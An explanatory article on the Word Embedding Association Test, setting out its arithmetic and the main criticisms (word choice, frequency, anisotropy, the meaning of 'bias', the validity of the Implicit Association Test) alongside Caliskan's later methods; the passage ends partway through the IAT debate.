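# Criticisms of the Word Embedding Association Test and Aylin Caliskan's responses

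## How the Word Embedding Association Test works and what Caliskan claimed for it

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) is a statistical method for measuring the associations in a body of text between groups or things and qualities, such as flowers and pleasantness or women and family life. It works on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words, and is modelled on a psychological experiment, the Implicit Association Test (IAT). Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) introduced it in the *Science* paper *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They reported that embeddings learned from ordinary web text reproduce a range of human biases, from a harmless preference for flowers over insects to less favourable associations with African-American names.

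Aylin Caliskan, the paper's first author, is a computer scientist who was then a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton and is now an associate professor at the University of Washington. She and her co-authors have since extended the method to images and speech, and her web page lists a 2026 version for the video generator Sora. Other researchers have disputed nearly every part of the method, and their objections are hard to follow without knowing its arithmetic.

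### Words as lists of numbers

A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents one word. Software learns the numbers from the words that appear near it in text. *Social biases in word embeddings and their relation to human cognition*, a 2021 handbook chapter by Caliskan and Lewis, gives the example of "plate" and "bowl", which get similar vectors because they appear near similar words, although nobody tells the software what either word means. Two words can have similar vectors without ever appearing next to each other, as long as mostly the same words surround both.

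The 2017 paper mainly used GloVe, an embedding method from Stanford. Caliskan and her co-authors downloaded pretrained vectors instead of training their own, which left them fewer choices to make and meant they were testing a component already in wide use. The training text was a web crawl of 840 billion tokens (roughly, words). GloVe counts how often words occur within ten words of each other and compresses the counts, in this case into 300 numbers for each of 2.2 million distinct tokens.

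To compare two words, the test takes the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$\cos(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}) = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2}}$$

Vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1, vectors at right angles have a cosine of 0, and opposite vectors have a cosine of −1. For example, if each word had two numbers instead of 300, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a cosine of 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. Doubling (3, 4) to (6, 8) would leave the cosine at 0.96, because cosine depends only on direction.

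GloVe, like word2vec and fastText, is a *static* embedding, which gives each word one vector regardless of the sentence it appears in. The name "Will" therefore shares a vector with the verb. *Contextual* models such as Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2, both released after the 2017 paper, compute a new vector for a word in each sentence. Anyone who applies WEAT to such a model first has to choose which sentences to put the words in.

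### The Implicit Association Test

The IAT infers a person's associations from how fast they sort words. Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998) introduced it in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*. The person sits at a keyboard with one finger on a left key and one on a right key while words appear on the screen one at a time. In the flowers and insects version, the session runs like this:

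1. Sort flower names to one key and insect names to the other.
2. Sort pleasant words ("happy", "peace") to one key and unpleasant words ("rotten", "ugly") to the other.
3. Do both at once, with flowers and pleasant words sharing a key, and insects and unpleasant words sharing the other.
4. Practise the flower and insect sorting again with the keys swapped.
5. Do both at once again, so that insects now share a key with pleasant words.

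Half the participants do the two combined tasks in the opposite order. Most people respond more slowly when insects and pleasant words share a key, and the test measures the size of that slowdown. It averaged 167 milliseconds among 32 psychology students. The effect size (the mean difference in log-transformed times, divided by its standard deviation across people) was 1.35, where 0.8 is conventionally considered large. The standard version now uses the same logic with seven blocks of trials, four of them combined tasks, as Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021) describe in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*.

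People taking an IAT don't have to state their opinions of the things being tested, such as insects. This made the test attractive for studying race and gender, where people may not want to say what they think or may not know. Caliskan and her co-authors adapted this approach to text. Because text has no reaction times, they treated a high cosine between two words' vectors as the counterpart of a fast response.

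### From cosines to an effect size

WEAT needs four lists of words. Two are *targets*, the things under comparison: call them $X$ (flowers) and $Y$ (insects). The other two are *attributes*: $A$ (pleasant words) and $B$ (unpleasant words). The calculation starts with a single word $w$ and asks how much closer it lies to $A$ than to $B$:

$$s(w,A,B) = \text{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(\mathbf{w},\mathbf{a}) - \text{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(\mathbf{w},\mathbf{b})$$

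Caliskan and Lewis illustrate this with the word "home". In their diagram, its similarities to "he", "him" and "man" are around 0.2, and those to "she", "her" and "woman" are between 0.7 and 0.8. Subtracting the female average from the male average gives −0.55, which means "home" is much more strongly associated with the female words.

Next, the test adds up the scores of all the words in $X$ and subtracts the total for $Y$. The result, written $s(X,Y,A,B)$, is the test statistic. It depends on the number of words and on the scale of the cosines, so researchers usually report the effect size instead:

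$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B) - \text{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\text{std-dev}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

Suppose $X$ holds two words that score 0.10 and 0.06, and $Y$ holds two that score 0.02 and −0.02. The means are 0.08 and 0, so they differ by 0.08. All four scores together have a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation (dividing by n) of 0.0447. So $d$ is 0.08/0.0447, or about 1.79.

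Dividing every score by ten gives the words in $X$ scores of 0.010 and 0.006 and those in $Y$ scores of 0.002 and −0.002. The gap between the means shrinks to 0.008, the standard deviation shrinks to 0.00447, and $d$ is still 1.79. The effect size measures how cleanly the two sets separate, not how large the raw differences are. An embedding in which flowers are only slightly more pleasant than insects can therefore get the same $d$ as one in which the gap is very large.

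Dividing by the standard deviation of all the scores together also keeps $d$ between −2 and 2, provided the sets are equal in size and the standard deviation is calculated with $n$ rather than $n - 1$. If every word in $X$ had one score and every word in $Y$ another, the standard deviation would be half the gap between them, and $d$ would be 2 or −2. Variation within the sets can only bring $d$ closer to 0. The usual Cohen's $d$ for two groups has no upper limit because it divides by the standard deviation within the groups. For the four scores above, that standard deviation is 0.02 and Cohen's $d$ would be 4. The familiar benchmark of 0.8 for a large effect therefore can't be applied to WEAT without some argument.

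A permutation test supplies the p-value. It pools the target words, splits them into two equal sets in every possible way, recomputes the test statistic for each split, and asks how often a random split does better than the real one:

$$p = \Pr_i\,[\,s(X_i,Y_i,A,B) > s(X,Y,A,B)\,]$$

Caliskan and her co-authors describe the permutation test as shuffling the attribute words, but their formula shuffles the target words. The four target words in the example can be split into two equal sets in only six ways. The real split gives 0.16 and no other split reaches it, so the p-value, counting the real split itself, is one in six, the smallest possible. An effect size of 1.79 can therefore come with almost no statistical evidence. Several of the 2017 tests use eight target words per set, which allows 12,870 splits.

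### The 2017 results

Caliskan and colleagues ran ten tests. They looked for IAT studies of general social attitudes that had published lists of words rather than pictures, and reused the lists. Eight of the tests have an IAT counterpart. The other two use names from a field experiment by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who had answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 identical résumés and found that applicants with European-American names were 50 per cent more likely to get an interview. The table gives the effect sizes for GloVe and for a rerun on word2vec vectors trained on Google News.

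| Targets | Attributes | IAT | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Instruments / weapons | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| European- / African-American names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| Same comparison, résumé-study names | Pleasant / unpleasant | none | 1.50 | 1.24 |
| Same comparison, résumé-study names | Pleasant / unpleasant (shorter list) | none | 1.28 | 0.72 |
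| Male / female names | Career / family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Maths / arts | Male / female terms | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Science / arts | Male / female terms | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Mental / physical disease | Temporary / permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Young / old people's names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

On GloVe, every result went in the expected direction with a p-value below 0.05. Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing these effect sizes with those from the IAT, because the "subjects" in their experiment are words, so the denominator measures the spread among words rather than among people. A larger effect size on the careers test therefore doesn't show that GloVe is more sexist about careers than the 39,000 people who took that IAT online.

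The word2vec results are less consistent. The effect for young and old names disappears, and the main race result falls from 1.41 to 0.58. Caliskan and her co-authors attribute this to a smaller corpus, in which many of the names are rare and their vectors noisy. Rare names had also been a problem with GloVe, where 18 of the 50 African-American names in the original IAT were too infrequent to use, and the team dropped 18 randomly chosen European-American names to match. The paper's supplement describes the word2vec effects as large in every test but one, which overstates the effects of 0.58 and 0.72.

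A companion method scores one word at a time. The 2017 paper named it the Word Embedding Factual Association Test, and it is essentially what later work calls the single-category WEAT, or SC-WEAT. It divides $s(w,A,B)$ by the standard deviation of the word's cosines with all the attribute words:

$$\frac{\text{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(\mathbf{w},\mathbf{a}) - \text{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(\mathbf{w},\mathbf{b})}{\text{std-dev}_{x\in A\cup B}\cos(\mathbf{w},\mathbf{x})}$$

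With female and male terms as the attributes, the team scored 50 occupation words and compared the scores with the share of women in each occupation in US labour statistics for 2015. The correlation was 0.90. For 50 first names given to both sexes, the correlation with the share of women among people with each name in the 1990 census was 0.84. The vectors cover only single words, so the team shortened "chemical engineer" to "engineer". It also discarded the 20% of names whose vectors looked least like those of names. Even so, these correlations link the embedding to public statistics, which none of the ten WEAT results does.

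### What the paper claimed

The claim closest to the data is that text carries "recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases". GloVe's only input is words and their neighbours, so its associations must come from the text or from how the method processes it. The team did not say whose biases these are. A web crawl does not represent any one population, and in their account a WEAT score is roughly an average over everyone who wrote the pages and cannot show how those writers differ.

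A broader claim is that machine learning absorbs these associations along with the rest of language. The draft's title included the word "necessarily", as did the title of the post in which Narayanan announced it, CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases*, published in 2016 on the blog of Princeton's technology policy centre. The *Science* title omits the word. In a note added to her own blog post about the draft, Bryson (2016) called the *Science* version "way better and more accurate". Caliskan still used the stronger wording in April 2017, when she told Popular Science that AI trained on human language is "going to necessarily imbibe these biases". The experiments covered two sets of static embeddings, so extending the claim to any system that learns language well is a prediction, though a reasonable one.

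The paper's claims about harm were more cautious. The team wrote that résumé-screening software "may" produce prejudiced outcomes if it takes in cultural stereotypes. Their one example from a working product was Google Translate, which turned Turkish sentences with the gender-neutral pronoun "o" into "he is a doctor" and "she is a nurse". In an earlier draft, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) had also imagined a crude program that rates film reviews by adding up the pleasantness of each word, and so would rate a review higher if its characters had European-American names. That result follows directly from the scores, but they themselves called the program a straw man. They did not test whether systems built on embeddings with higher WEAT scores treat people worse.

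They also argued that their results add to the credibility of the IAT, and raised the possibility that *all* implicit human biases show up in the statistics of language. They proposed a new default explanation for prejudice, that people simply pick it up by learning to talk, which researchers should check before looking for anything more elaborate. Caliskan and Lewis later treated this as a hypothesis that still needed direct tests, since text and minds could also match because prejudiced people write prejudiced text. They thought this was almost certainly happening too, and that both explanations could be true.

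Getting from a WEAT score to a claim that software harms someone takes four steps, and critics have questioned each of them:

1. The score reflects associations in the text, and not the choice of words, their frequency or the geometry of the vectors.
2. Those associations are bias in a sense that matters.
3. They match the implicit biases of human beings.
4. They predict unfair results in the applications that use the embeddings.

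## Whether the score reflects associations in text or artefacts of word choice, frequency and geometry

A WEAT score is evidence about a text only if it doesn't depend too heavily on which words the researcher picked, how common those words are, or how the software arranges its vectors. In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) offered two proofs to argue that the score depends so much on word choice and frequency that WEAT "systematically overestimates bias".

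### Two proofs and what they assume

The first proof concerns frequency. GloVe and word2vec both in effect compress a huge table of how strongly each word goes with every other word. If the compression lost nothing, the inner product of two vectors (the sum of the products of their matching numbers) would equal the table's entry for that pair of words, up to a constant. A word $w$ that goes equally well with $x$ and $y$ would then have the same inner product with both. But cosine similarity divides the inner product by the vectors' lengths, which vary with how common the words are.

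Suppose $w$ has an inner product of 2 with each attribute word and a length of 2, while $x$ has a length of 4 and $y$ a length of 2.5. The cosines are

$$\cos(\mathbf{w},\mathbf{x}) = \frac{2}{2\times 4} = 0.25, \qquad \cos(\mathbf{w},\mathbf{y}) = \frac{2}{2\times 2.5} = 0.40$$

and $w$ gets a score of −0.15, although the text ties it no more closely to $y$ than to $x$. In a full WEAT some of this cancels, because the test subtracts one target set's scores from the other's. It doesn't all cancel unless both target sets are equally close to the attribute words overall. A second word of length 2 with inner products of 1 would score −0.075, so the test would find a difference between two words that have no preference at all.

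The second proof concerns word choice. With one word in each of the four sets, the effect size is always 2 or −2, its limits, however small the gap between the two target words' scores. Ethayarajh and colleagues used this to show that "door" is more male than "curtain" when the attribute words are "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they are "man" and "woman". They describe both results as highly significant, with p-values of 0. But two target words can be split in only two ways, so WEAT's p-value formula can return only 0 or 0.5, and counting the actual split turns the 0 into 0.5. Word choice can produce whichever result someone wants from a one-word test, but the 2017 tests used between 6 and 32 words per target set, and the example doesn't show that those are as easy to manipulate.

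Neither proof establishes that WEAT *systematically* overestimates bias. The second shows inflation only in tests far smaller than any Caliskan ran. In the first, unequal word frequency can hide an association as well as create one. With the vector lengths above, a word whose inner products are 3.2 with $x$ and 2 with $y$ is more strongly associated with $x$, yet both cosines are 0.40 and the score is zero.

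The first proof also assumes perfect reconstruction, meaning compression that loses nothing, and real embeddings fall some way short of that. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained word2vec on Wikipedia and compared the gender associations in the text with those in the vectors. For 68 words, such as "nurse", taken from stereotyped analogies, the average strength rose from 0.253 in the text to 0.450 in the vectors. For 200 neutral words it hardly changed (0.125 and 0.119). "Architect" switched from slightly female to slightly male. They attribute the amplification to embeddings placing words close together when they share neighbours, even if the words seldom occur side by side. The exact sizes depend on constants they had to estimate, but amplification is arguably a bigger problem than either proof for anyone using embeddings to measure the strength of a text's associations.

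They made the comparison with their proposed replacement for WEAT, the relational inner product association (RIPA). For a single pair of words it is

$$\beta = \frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{y})}{\lVert \mathbf{x}-\mathbf{y}\rVert}$$

which measures how far $w$ lies along the line from, say, "woman" to "man". For several pairs it uses the main direction that their differences share. RIPA doesn't divide by the separate lengths of $x$ and $y$, so the word in the first example correctly gets zero. It does need attribute words that come in natural pairs, which WEAT's pleasant and unpleasant words don't. It also has no significance test. Ethayarajh and colleagues left that out deliberately, because whether an association is a fluke depends on how often the words occurred together, and the vectors alone don't contain that information.

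Caliskan has since adopted a rule that deals with the second proof. In *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022) require at least eight words for each concept, on the grounds that fewer can't represent it properly. They don't cite Ethayarajh, so the rule isn't a reply to the proof. One of the ten original tests, on mental and physical disease, would fail the rule because it has only six words in each target set and seven in each attribute set. Longer lists also don't remove the effect of word frequency unless the words on both sides happen to be equally common.

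Robert Wolfe, a co-author of that 2022 paper, later took up a related complaint about WEAT, that dividing by the standard deviation hides how small the raw differences are. *ML-EAT* (Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe, 2024) cites Ethayarajh for the point. Its multilevel test reports the usual $d$, a separate effect size for each target set, and the four underlying average cosines. Applied to the 2017 GloVe vectors, it shows that the maths and arts result ($d$ = 1.05) comes from very small differences. Maths words have an average cosine of 0.10 with male terms and 0.09 with female terms, and arts words have 0.23 and 0.24.

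The separate effect sizes also change what some of the results mean. Old people's names are associated with pleasant words, but less strongly than young people's names are. In two of the three race tests, neither set of names has a significant association with pleasant or unpleasant words on its own. Only the tests of flowers and insects and of instruments and weapons show the pattern a reader would probably assume, with one target set associated with pleasant words and the other with unpleasant words. These findings don't make the 2017 effect sizes wrong, since WEAT was always a relative measure, but they do make "the embedding associates African-American names with unpleasantness" a poor summary of what the test found.

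### Word frequency and the masculine default

Frequency matters most for another result in the 2022 paper. Caliskan and colleagues used the single-category test, SC-WEAT, to score the most common words in GloVe and fastText against eight female words (such as "she", "woman" and "sister") and their eight male counterparts. The table shows the share of words that were closer to the male words.

| Most frequent words | GloVe | fastText |
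|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 93% | 83% |
| Top 1,000 | 77% | 65% |
| Top 10,000 | 65% | 58% |
| Top 100,000 | 55% | 57% |

They took this as direct evidence of a "masculine default", a culture's tendency to treat men as the standard case, and concluded that text on the internet consists mainly of content related to men.

Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, found much the same pattern in embeddings trained on the English Wikipedia with its words in random order. They repeated the shuffling and training five times and averaged the scores. Shuffling keeps each word's frequency but gives it random neighbours, so no word can have a real association with men or women. Frequent words still leaned male, with large average effects for words that occur more than about 10,000 times. In GloVe, rare words leaned female.

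The likely cause is that embeddings store frequency along with meaning, so very common words end up near other very common words. Both teams' word lists included "he" and "she", which occur 11.8 million and 3.5 million times in Wikipedia. Ethayarajh and his co-authors had thought the frequency problem would usually go unnoticed with gender, because "man" and "woman" or "boy" and "girl" are about equally common.

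Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, then changed the frequencies directly by deleting random sentences containing "he" from Wikipedia until the word occurred a million, 100,000 or 10,000 times. They retrained the embeddings each time. Random deletion leaves the mix of contexts around "he" roughly unchanged, so a sound measure should give about the same scores. With GloVe, once "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess", while "lioness" moved towards the male side. With FastText, every word scored as female. Word2vec was less affected, and the distortion was limited to frequent words.

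In the smallest of these corpora, occurrences of "he" had been cut by a factor of more than a thousand, whereas the natural ratio of "he" to "she" is a little over three to one. The reversals therefore show that frequency alone can change the sign of a score, but not that it usually does. Valentini and colleagues suggest choosing attribute sets with similar average frequencies, or duplicating documents to balance them, but concede that balancing many words at once is hard.

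It is unclear how much of the 77% is an artefact. The shuffling experiment used the same 16 gender words, and its scores differ from SC-WEAT scores only in not being divided by the standard deviation, which can't change their sign. But Valentini and colleagues don't cite Caliskan's 2022 paper, and they used different GloVe vectors. They do show that the artefact would by itself produce a male majority that shrinks as rarer words are included, so the figures of 93% and 55% can't count as direct evidence about contexts. They also point out that the shortage of female words is itself a kind of bias, which researchers can measure by counting. The three-to-one ratio of "he" to "she" is better evidence of a masculine default than the SC-WEAT percentages.

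Bias can also be measured from word counts instead of vectors. Valentini and colleagues tried a measure based on pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word appears near the female words with how often it appears near the male ones, allowing for how common each set is. The measure showed no clear trend with frequency in real or shuffled text, though it leaned slightly male throughout. However, it captures only direct neighbours and misses synonyms.

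Caliskan and her co-authors knew that frequency affects embeddings. Their 2022 paper cites earlier findings that frequency shifts the gender direction in static embeddings and that rare names from marginalised groups get the most negative associations in language models. But they treat frequency mainly as a sign of whom people write about, and do not correct for how often the gender words occur. Their results on content look more robust. When they clustered frequent words with clear gender associations, the male clusters included engineering, sport and war, and the female ones cooking, appearance and sexual content. It is hard to see how frequency alone would produce this division by topic, which separates words such as "circuit" and "cinnamon".

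Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues found in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions* that WEAT scores from the tweets of 214 American metropolitan areas correlated at 0.23 with residents' average scores on the race IAT. The correlation fell to a non-significant 0.06 once they controlled for the relative frequency of Black names. Embeddings tend to put rare words near negative ones, so WEAT scores were high where people seldom mentioned Black names.

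### Choosing the sentences

Early adaptations of WEAT to contextual models, which need a sentence around each word, used bland templates such as "This is …". In 2021, Wei Guo and Caliskan proposed the Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) as an alternative. It collects thousands of real sentences for each word from Reddit comments, computes WEAT effect sizes on random selections of them, and combines the results as a meta-analysis combines separate studies. CEAT thus treats the choice of sentence as random variation to average over, so a researcher's choice of template can't bias the result.

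Husse and Spitz (2022), in *Mind Your Bias*, re-ran CEAT alongside competing tests and described their results as only marginally different from the originals. That is accurate for ELMo, an early contextual model, where the flowers and insects test scored 1.32 against the original 1.35 and the main race test 0.46 against 0.47, but it understates the changes on the other two models. On BERT, the disease test fell from 0.40 to 0.02, and a test comparing European-American men with African-American women fell from 0.98 to 0.54. On GPT-2, the score for this second test changed sign, from −0.19 to 0.48. Husse and Spitz attribute this to keeping compound words whole where Guo and Caliskan had shortened them (for example, "fried-chicken" to "chicken"). If that explanation is right, CEAT makes the choice of sentences less arbitrary, but its scores still depend on the choice of words as much as before.

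The template methods fared worse. Husse and Spitz traced some of the odd results published for these methods to a coding error that fetched vectors for characters instead of words. Correcting the error helped to move ELMo's score on the careers test from −0.38 to 1.38. CEAT's weakness is that it uses so many samples that almost every score is statistically significant. Across five models, the only non-significant scores were for gender in one model, and a score of 0.02 was significant at the 1% level.

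### Vectors that crowd together

CEAT still relies on cosines, which barely distinguish one word from another in many contextual models because the vectors crowd into a narrow range of directions, a property called anisotropy. In two dimensions, for example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 99/101, or 0.98, because both have the same large first number. Without that shared part, they become (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, measured the average cosine between randomly chosen vectors and got 0.997 for GPT-2 and 0.821 for BERT, compared with 0.192 for GloVe and 0.059 for word2vec.

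Their remedy is a standard transformation called whitening. It subtracts the average vector $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ and then rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction:

$$\mathbf{z} = \Sigma^{-1/2}(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the vectors vary in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. Ono and colleagues estimated it from up to 100,000 samples per model and ran the ten original tests on seven models before and after whitening. Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance and 10 gained it. Eight of the 12 losses were on race tests. BERT's results on all three race tests lost significance, and in a smaller GloVe model than Caliskan's the main race effect dropped from 0.95 to 0.24. Ono and colleagues don't know why race accounts for so many of the losses.

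For GPT-2, the corrected results are easier to believe than the raw ones. Before whitening, its vectors associated weapons with pleasantness more than they did musical instruments ($d$ = −0.87). Afterwards, the effect was 1.05 in the expected direction. Whitening also made its cosines agree much better with human ratings of word similarity, raising the correlation on one benchmark from 0.26 to 0.62. The case for whitening is weaker for word2vec, which had little anisotropy to begin with. Three of its ten WEAT results lost significance after whitening, even though its agreement with human ratings got slightly worse on two of three benchmarks. Whitening enlarges the directions in which vectors hardly vary, which may add noise. Ono and colleagues recommend reporting both sets of scores and don't claim that earlier findings are invalid.

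Caliskan's group had already begun to deal with the problem. Wolfe and Caliskan argued in 2022 that association tests on such models need some processing of the vectors first. A 2023 paper by Shiva Omrani Sabbaghi, Wolfe and Caliskan then dropped cosine altogether. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations*, who reuse the method, describe how it works:

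1. Train a linear classifier to separate the vectors of pleasant words from those of unpleasant words. The classifier's weights give a direction in the space that runs from unpleasant to pleasant.
2. Take the inner product of each vector of interest with that direction, which gives its valence (how pleasant it is).
3. Subtract one group's average valence from the other's and divide by the joint standard deviation, as in WEAT.

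Anything that all the vectors share adds the same amount to every valence score and cancels in the subtraction, so a common direction no longer obscures the differences. Zhang and colleagues compared valence scores from four recent language models with human ratings of the same words and found correlations between 0.75 and 0.87. When a model split a word into pieces, they used the last piece. Projection is Caliskan's clearest change of method on geometry, but her group hasn't adopted it throughout. Ono and colleagues note that the group's 2026 test for the video generator Sora still uses cosine. Projection also doesn't remove the frequency problem. People use pleasant words more often than unpleasant ones, so a classifier that learns to tell them apart could partly be learning to tell common words from rare ones.

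## What counts as bias, and what the dispute over the Implicit Association Test implies

Even a score free of artefacts would show only that some words are associated with others in a text. Whether that counts as bias depends on the definition, and Caliskan and colleagues used a broader one than most readers would expect. They explained that bias in machine learning generally means prior information, which any intelligent system needs to act. It becomes a problem when the information comes from aspects of human culture that lead to harmful behaviour. They called such biases "stereotyped" and actions based on them "prejudiced".

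Under these definitions, WEAT detects prior information, and the reader has to judge whether an association is harmless or a stereotype, because the same formula produces both the flower and the race results. The paper's abstract adds a further category, associations that are "simply veridical", such as those between occupations and the sex of the people who do them. But an accurate association can still do harm, for example when a translation program renders a sentence about a male nurse as "She is a nurse" because most nurses are women.

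Occupational associations may not purely reflect who does each job either. Caliskan and Lewis discuss a 2018 study in which Garg and colleagues compared the gender associations of occupations in Google News vectors with two other measures. The actual share of women in each job explained 45% of the variation in these associations, while crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female the job was explained 66%. The gap suggests that the vectors reflect more than labour statistics, but it doesn't show how much of the association is stereotype, because the two measures overlap.

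### Who is harmed, and how

Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, objected that researchers use "bias" for many behaviours of language software and seldom explain what is wrong with those behaviours. They surveyed 146 papers, 54 of them on embeddings, and classified each paper's motives and methods by the kind of harm involved. *Allocational* harms arise when a system unfairly distributes jobs, credit or other opportunities and resources between groups. *Representational* harms arise when a system shows a group in a less favourable light, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists.

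| Category | Papers with this motive | Papers with a method for it |
|---|---|---|
| Allocational harms | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harms | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations with a group's language | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |

A paper can appear in several rows, and the table leaves out 20 surveys and frameworks. About a third of the papers had no apparent moral motive, and these often treated bias as a problem of accuracy. Others measured stereotyping but justified the work by the imagined effects of stereotyping on something else, usually résumé screening. Blodgett and colleagues found this especially common in papers on embeddings. They don't give the 2017 paper as an example, but its untested warning about résumé-screening software fits the description fairly well.

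Blodgett and colleagues give a mixed assessment of WEAT. They use it to show how loosely people talk about "racial bias", which can mean a WEAT result for names, a sentiment program that scores sentences differently depending on the names in them, or a filter that rates tweets in African-American English as more offensive. The first two concern how text portrays Black people, while the last concerns how software treats what they write. Blodgett and colleagues also criticise most methods for ignoring research outside computing, but they name WEAT as a notable exception because it draws on the IAT.

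They make three recommendations:

1. Draw on research outside computing about language and social hierarchies, and treat representational harms as harmful in their own right.
2. State explicitly why a system's behaviour is harmful, in what ways, and to whom.
3. Study the lived experience of the people affected, and question the power that technologists have over them.

Work on the tweet filters illustrates the second recommendation. If a filter rates African-American English as more offensive, readers may think worse of the dialect, platforms may remove more of its speakers' posts, and speakers may have to change how they write. These are specific harms to identifiable people, whereas a WEAT result for names does not show who is harmed or how.

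The demand doesn't apply equally to everything in the 2017 paper. Blodgett and colleagues excluded from their survey any work that uses language software to measure bias in society, such as Garg's, and much of the 2017 paper has that aim. Researchers studying what web text contains don't need to identify who is harmed, any more than pollsters surveying public opinion do. The demand applies when someone uses a WEAT score to judge software.

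Caliskan's later work does use association tests that way. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), with Caliskan as last author, apply them to 131 models that link images and text. They cite Blodgett's paper when describing the tests as "grounded in literature in cognitive and experimental psychology", and they strengthened that grounding by switching to attribute words and images that people had rated for pleasantness. This is a fair use of what Blodgett and colleagues wrote about WEAT, but it meets only the demand to draw on other fields, because psychology can show that an association resembles a human one without showing whom it hurts.

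In their test of gender and pleasantness, Ghate and colleagues count a model as stereotyped in the expected direction if it associates pleasantness more with women than with men, because earlier studies found that pattern. When better-performing models associated it more with men, the researchers described this as an emergent stereotype. A score on either side of zero therefore counts as a bias. The score doesn't show that either association is harmful. That would take a separate argument, such as that warm stereotypes hold women back at work or that cold ones hurt men.

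One could defend the test by arguing that representational harms count in their own right, so a test of stereotyping needn't trace any later effect. That argument works for search results or generated pictures, which people see, but nobody sees a word vector. Anyone calling the vector itself a representational harm would have to show that the association reaches something a person reads, watches or is judged by.

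### What the IAT measures

If WEAT depends on psychology to be more than a calculation about words, the quality of that psychology matters. Psychologists still disagree about what the IAT measures, more than twenty years after it appeared.

Researchers agree more about the reliability of the Implicit Association Test. According to Greenwald and colleagues, scores from the same people on two occasions correlate at 0.50 on average across 58 studies, while internal consistency within a session averages 0.80. They take the 0.50 correlation to mean that about half of the variation in a single set of scores reflects something lasting about the people tested. They consider this adequate for comparing groups but not for diagnosing one person. As with blood pressure, repeated measurement improves reliability, and averaging eight tests taken over two years raised it to 0.89. Elder, Wilson and Calanchini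 (2024) likewise describe implicit measures as often unstable over time despite adequate reliability within a session.

Estimates of how well the IAT predicts behaviour have fallen. In 2009 Greenwald and three co-authors put the average correlation at 0.236 for tests of attitudes to Black and white people. Oswald and colleagues put it at 0.148 for race and ethnicity in 2013, and Kurdi and colleagues at about 0.10 for behaviour between social groups in 2019. Squaring these correlations gives 5.6%, 2.2% and about 1% of the variation in behaviour, though the three analyses covered different sets of studies. Results also depend on the version of the test. Axt, Buttrick and Feng compared four indirect measures across 250 outcomes in *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* (2023). No two measures led to the same conclusion in more than 75% of analyses,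 and the single-category IAT, the human counterpart of SC-WEAT, performed best.

The sharpest criticism of the IAT is that it may not measure anything that a questionnaire doesn't. In *The Implicit Association Test* (2021), the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack argued that few studies had tested this. If indirect measures capture a separate, implicit attitude, they should correlate more strongly with each other than with self-reports. For race, the IAT correlated at 0.31 with self-ratings and only 0.24 with evaluative priming, another indirect measure. For self-esteem, the figures were 0.13 and 0.02. These raw correlations can't settle the question, because a noisy measure correlates weakly with everything. Both sides therefore fitted statistical models to try to separate the attitude from the noise.

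The data came from Michelangelo Vianello and Yoav Bar-Anan, who replied in *Can the Implicit Association Test Measure Automatic Judgment?* (2021) that other defensible modelling choices give different results. Schimmack (2021) compared their model with his own in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*. In Vianello and Bar-Anan's model, implicit racial attitudes predicted interracial contact beyond what explicit attitudes did, with a coefficient of −0.12 (p = 0.019), while the coefficient in Schimmack's model was 0.09 (p = 0.588). He points out that his model is simpler and fits better. But its standard error for this coefficient is 0.18, so the result is compatible with both −0.12 and zero. Vianello and Bar-Anan's model also has a problem with political attitudes, where the implicit and explicit factors correlate at 0.9, which leaves little variance for a separate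 implicit attitude to explain.

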